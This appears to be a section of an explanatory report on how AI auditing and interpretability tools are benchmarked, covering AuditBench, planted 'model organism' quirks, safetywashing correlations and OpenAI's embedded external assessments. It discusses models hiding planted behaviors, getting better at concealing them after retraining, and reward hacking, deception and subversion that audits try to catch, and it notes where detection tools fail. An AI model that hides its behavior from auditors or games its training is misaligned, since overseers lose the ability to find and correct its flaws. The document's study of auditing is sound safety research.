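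These tools reveal what a model has learned to do but not how it does it. That may be enough to decide against releasing the model. Knowing the mechanism becomes more important after the developer retrains the model, because the behavior may be gone or the model may only have become better at hiding it. A tool's AuditBench score does not depend on whether it can tell these two outcomes apart.

The scoring is also lenient towards false accusations. At a 58% success rate, about 94% of all guesses would be wrong if each successful run contained one correct guess. Some of those wrong guesses might describe real quirks of the original Llama model, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. But every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so an investigator never has to conclude that nothing is wrong, which is one of the most important conclusions to get right in a real audit.

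### Planted and natural behavior

Researchers call a model with a planted behavior a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Julian Minder and others showed that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations that simple tools can read, and that mixing in unrelated training data weakens these traces.

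Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted most of the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers blended it into the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was usually harder still to find in models that learned it by imitating another model's replies. The researchers left SAEs out of the main results because the SAEs gave little valid signal.

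These models have only about a billion parameters, and no training method was consistently easiest to detect. But a benchmark that uses only one method may rank tools by how well they detect that method. AuditBench reduces this risk by using four kinds of models, although all of them got their behavior from additional training on a narrow topic.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the planted behaviors are always present. It tested 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which use Qwen instead of Llama. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so an investigator who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find. These standards are stricter than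 AuditBench's own, and the test provides no direct evidence about the Llama models in the main results.

Training can also damage a model so much that it no longer resembles anything a developer would release. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a model with a planted behavior keeps its general abilities. Its survey of earlier work lists Marks and colleagues as reporting only how often the target behavior appeared.

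In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for strange behavior that no one had planted, then edit the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

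Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers. A second AI agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behavior. "Yes" was correct if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" was correct if the change was at most 15.

Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs did not improve the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The same was true with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had tried overnight to find better ways to use the tools. The tools' output often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected the two. For natural language autoencoders, the output made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. At least three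 of the paper's four authors had helped to create activation oracles, which makes the negative result more credible.

Karvonen and colleagues studied natural rather than planted behavior, but they also changed the task. In an auditing game, an investigator has to discover an unknown behavior, whereas they showed the predictor the behavior and asked what caused it. They also excluded steering and patching, which can test causes directly, because an agent using them could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their study is therefore better evidence that these tools struggle to identify causes than that they can't find natural flaws.

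### Safetywashing

A benchmark can have "safety" in its name and measure something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. They test for it by checking whether more capable models automatically get better safety scores.

They first put the scores of $m$ models on a range of ordinary ability tests into a table $B$, with each test rescaled to have the same average and spread. They then find the direction $v$ along which the models differ most, which gives model $i$ a single capability score,

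$$c_i = (Bv)_i.$$

Finally, they rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings. If there are no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both, except that the third and fourth change places, the sum is 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

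The table gives some results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Winogender | Handling pronouns without gender bias | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing the site's visitors | 62.1% |
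| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track general ability. A company could improve its score on those just by training a larger model. They found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to whether a benchmark measured something distinct, so they want creators of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation.

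If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a higher score is weak evidence of progress beyond building a more capable model. The property it measures can still be important, since people do want truthful models. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

### Applying the test to interpretability tools

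Ren and colleagues did not cover research on transparency or trojans because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Several now exist, including MIB, AxBench and AuditBench, but Ren and colleagues' test can't be applied to them directly. The test compares models, whereas these benchmarks compare tools, and a tool such as an SAE has no general capability score.

Comparing tools on the same model already removes much of the problem. Ren and colleagues give a similar example from calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, so it is misleading for comparing their calibration. It can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to drop such restrictions once a benchmark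 becomes popular. They prefer a score that separates safety from ability by design.

In an auditing benchmark, general ability can enter through the investigator. Suppose a weak investigator succeeds in 35% of runs by chatting and 55% with a new tool, while a stronger one succeeds in 70% with or without it. A team could raise its score from 55% to 70% by switching investigators, although the tool's contribution would have fallen from 20 points to zero. The figure to compare is therefore

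$$U = s_{\text{tool}} - s_{\text{chat}},$$

where both success rates come from the same investigator. For AuditBench's bulk text completion, $U$ is 22.5 points, and for honesty steering it is −13.2. Researchers could adapt Ren and colleagues' test by measuring $U$ with many investigators and checking how it varies with their ability. AuditBench's main results use only one investigator.

A tool's score can also depend on the model under study. On AxBench, prompting did much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while SAEs scored about the same on both. Two models are too few for a meaningful correlation, but the results suggest that tool rankings can change as models improve. A tool that depends on a model's cooperation could score higher as models improve and still fail on a model that doesn't cooperate.

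None of this would show whether a benchmark measures something relevant to safety. For tool benchmarks, checking whether the highest-ranked tools also find more real problems would be more informative.

### Audits of real models

Companies have begun to take notice of such findings. Anthropic used steering to investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and other developers are bringing in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

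Goodfire's role involves interpretability most directly, because its researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The staff needed to know why a particular system had misbehaved, which they could not have learned from any public ranking.

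Goodfire's work with models from the research institute Ai2 suggests what such a customer might want. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the model's other improvements. A leaderboard could score each step separately, but the developer benefits from knowing the cause and having a fix for its own model.

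Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model gaming its training score). Transluce's staff will see models' unedited written reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and safety documents. The announcement doesn't mention access to activations, so the work creates more demand for scrutiny of tests, including their blind spots, than for interpretability. Apollo Research's assignment is closer to the problem of hidden goals, since one of the four areas in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether investigators could detect reasoning relevant to subversion.

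Investigators can do well in these audits by giving a convincing answer about one system, even if the method is old and the answer would not generalize. They can also get credit for reporting what they failed to establish. For example, Transluce will say which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Reporting such limits usually does not help a leaderboard entry.

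A company that commissions an audit has a lot of influence over which questions the auditors study. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, can ask it to redact confidential information, and doesn't let it publish results about internal-only models. Transluce is not taking payment, and OpenAI's oversight committee will receive the full report. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

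Critics cited in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors' access was much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

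An auditor who finds no flaws in a model also has no answer key to show whether it had any. A developer could roughly estimate how far to trust such a result by secretly planting flaws in the models that auditors examine and measuring the share they find. The estimate would probably be too optimistic if natural flaws are harder to detect than planted ones.
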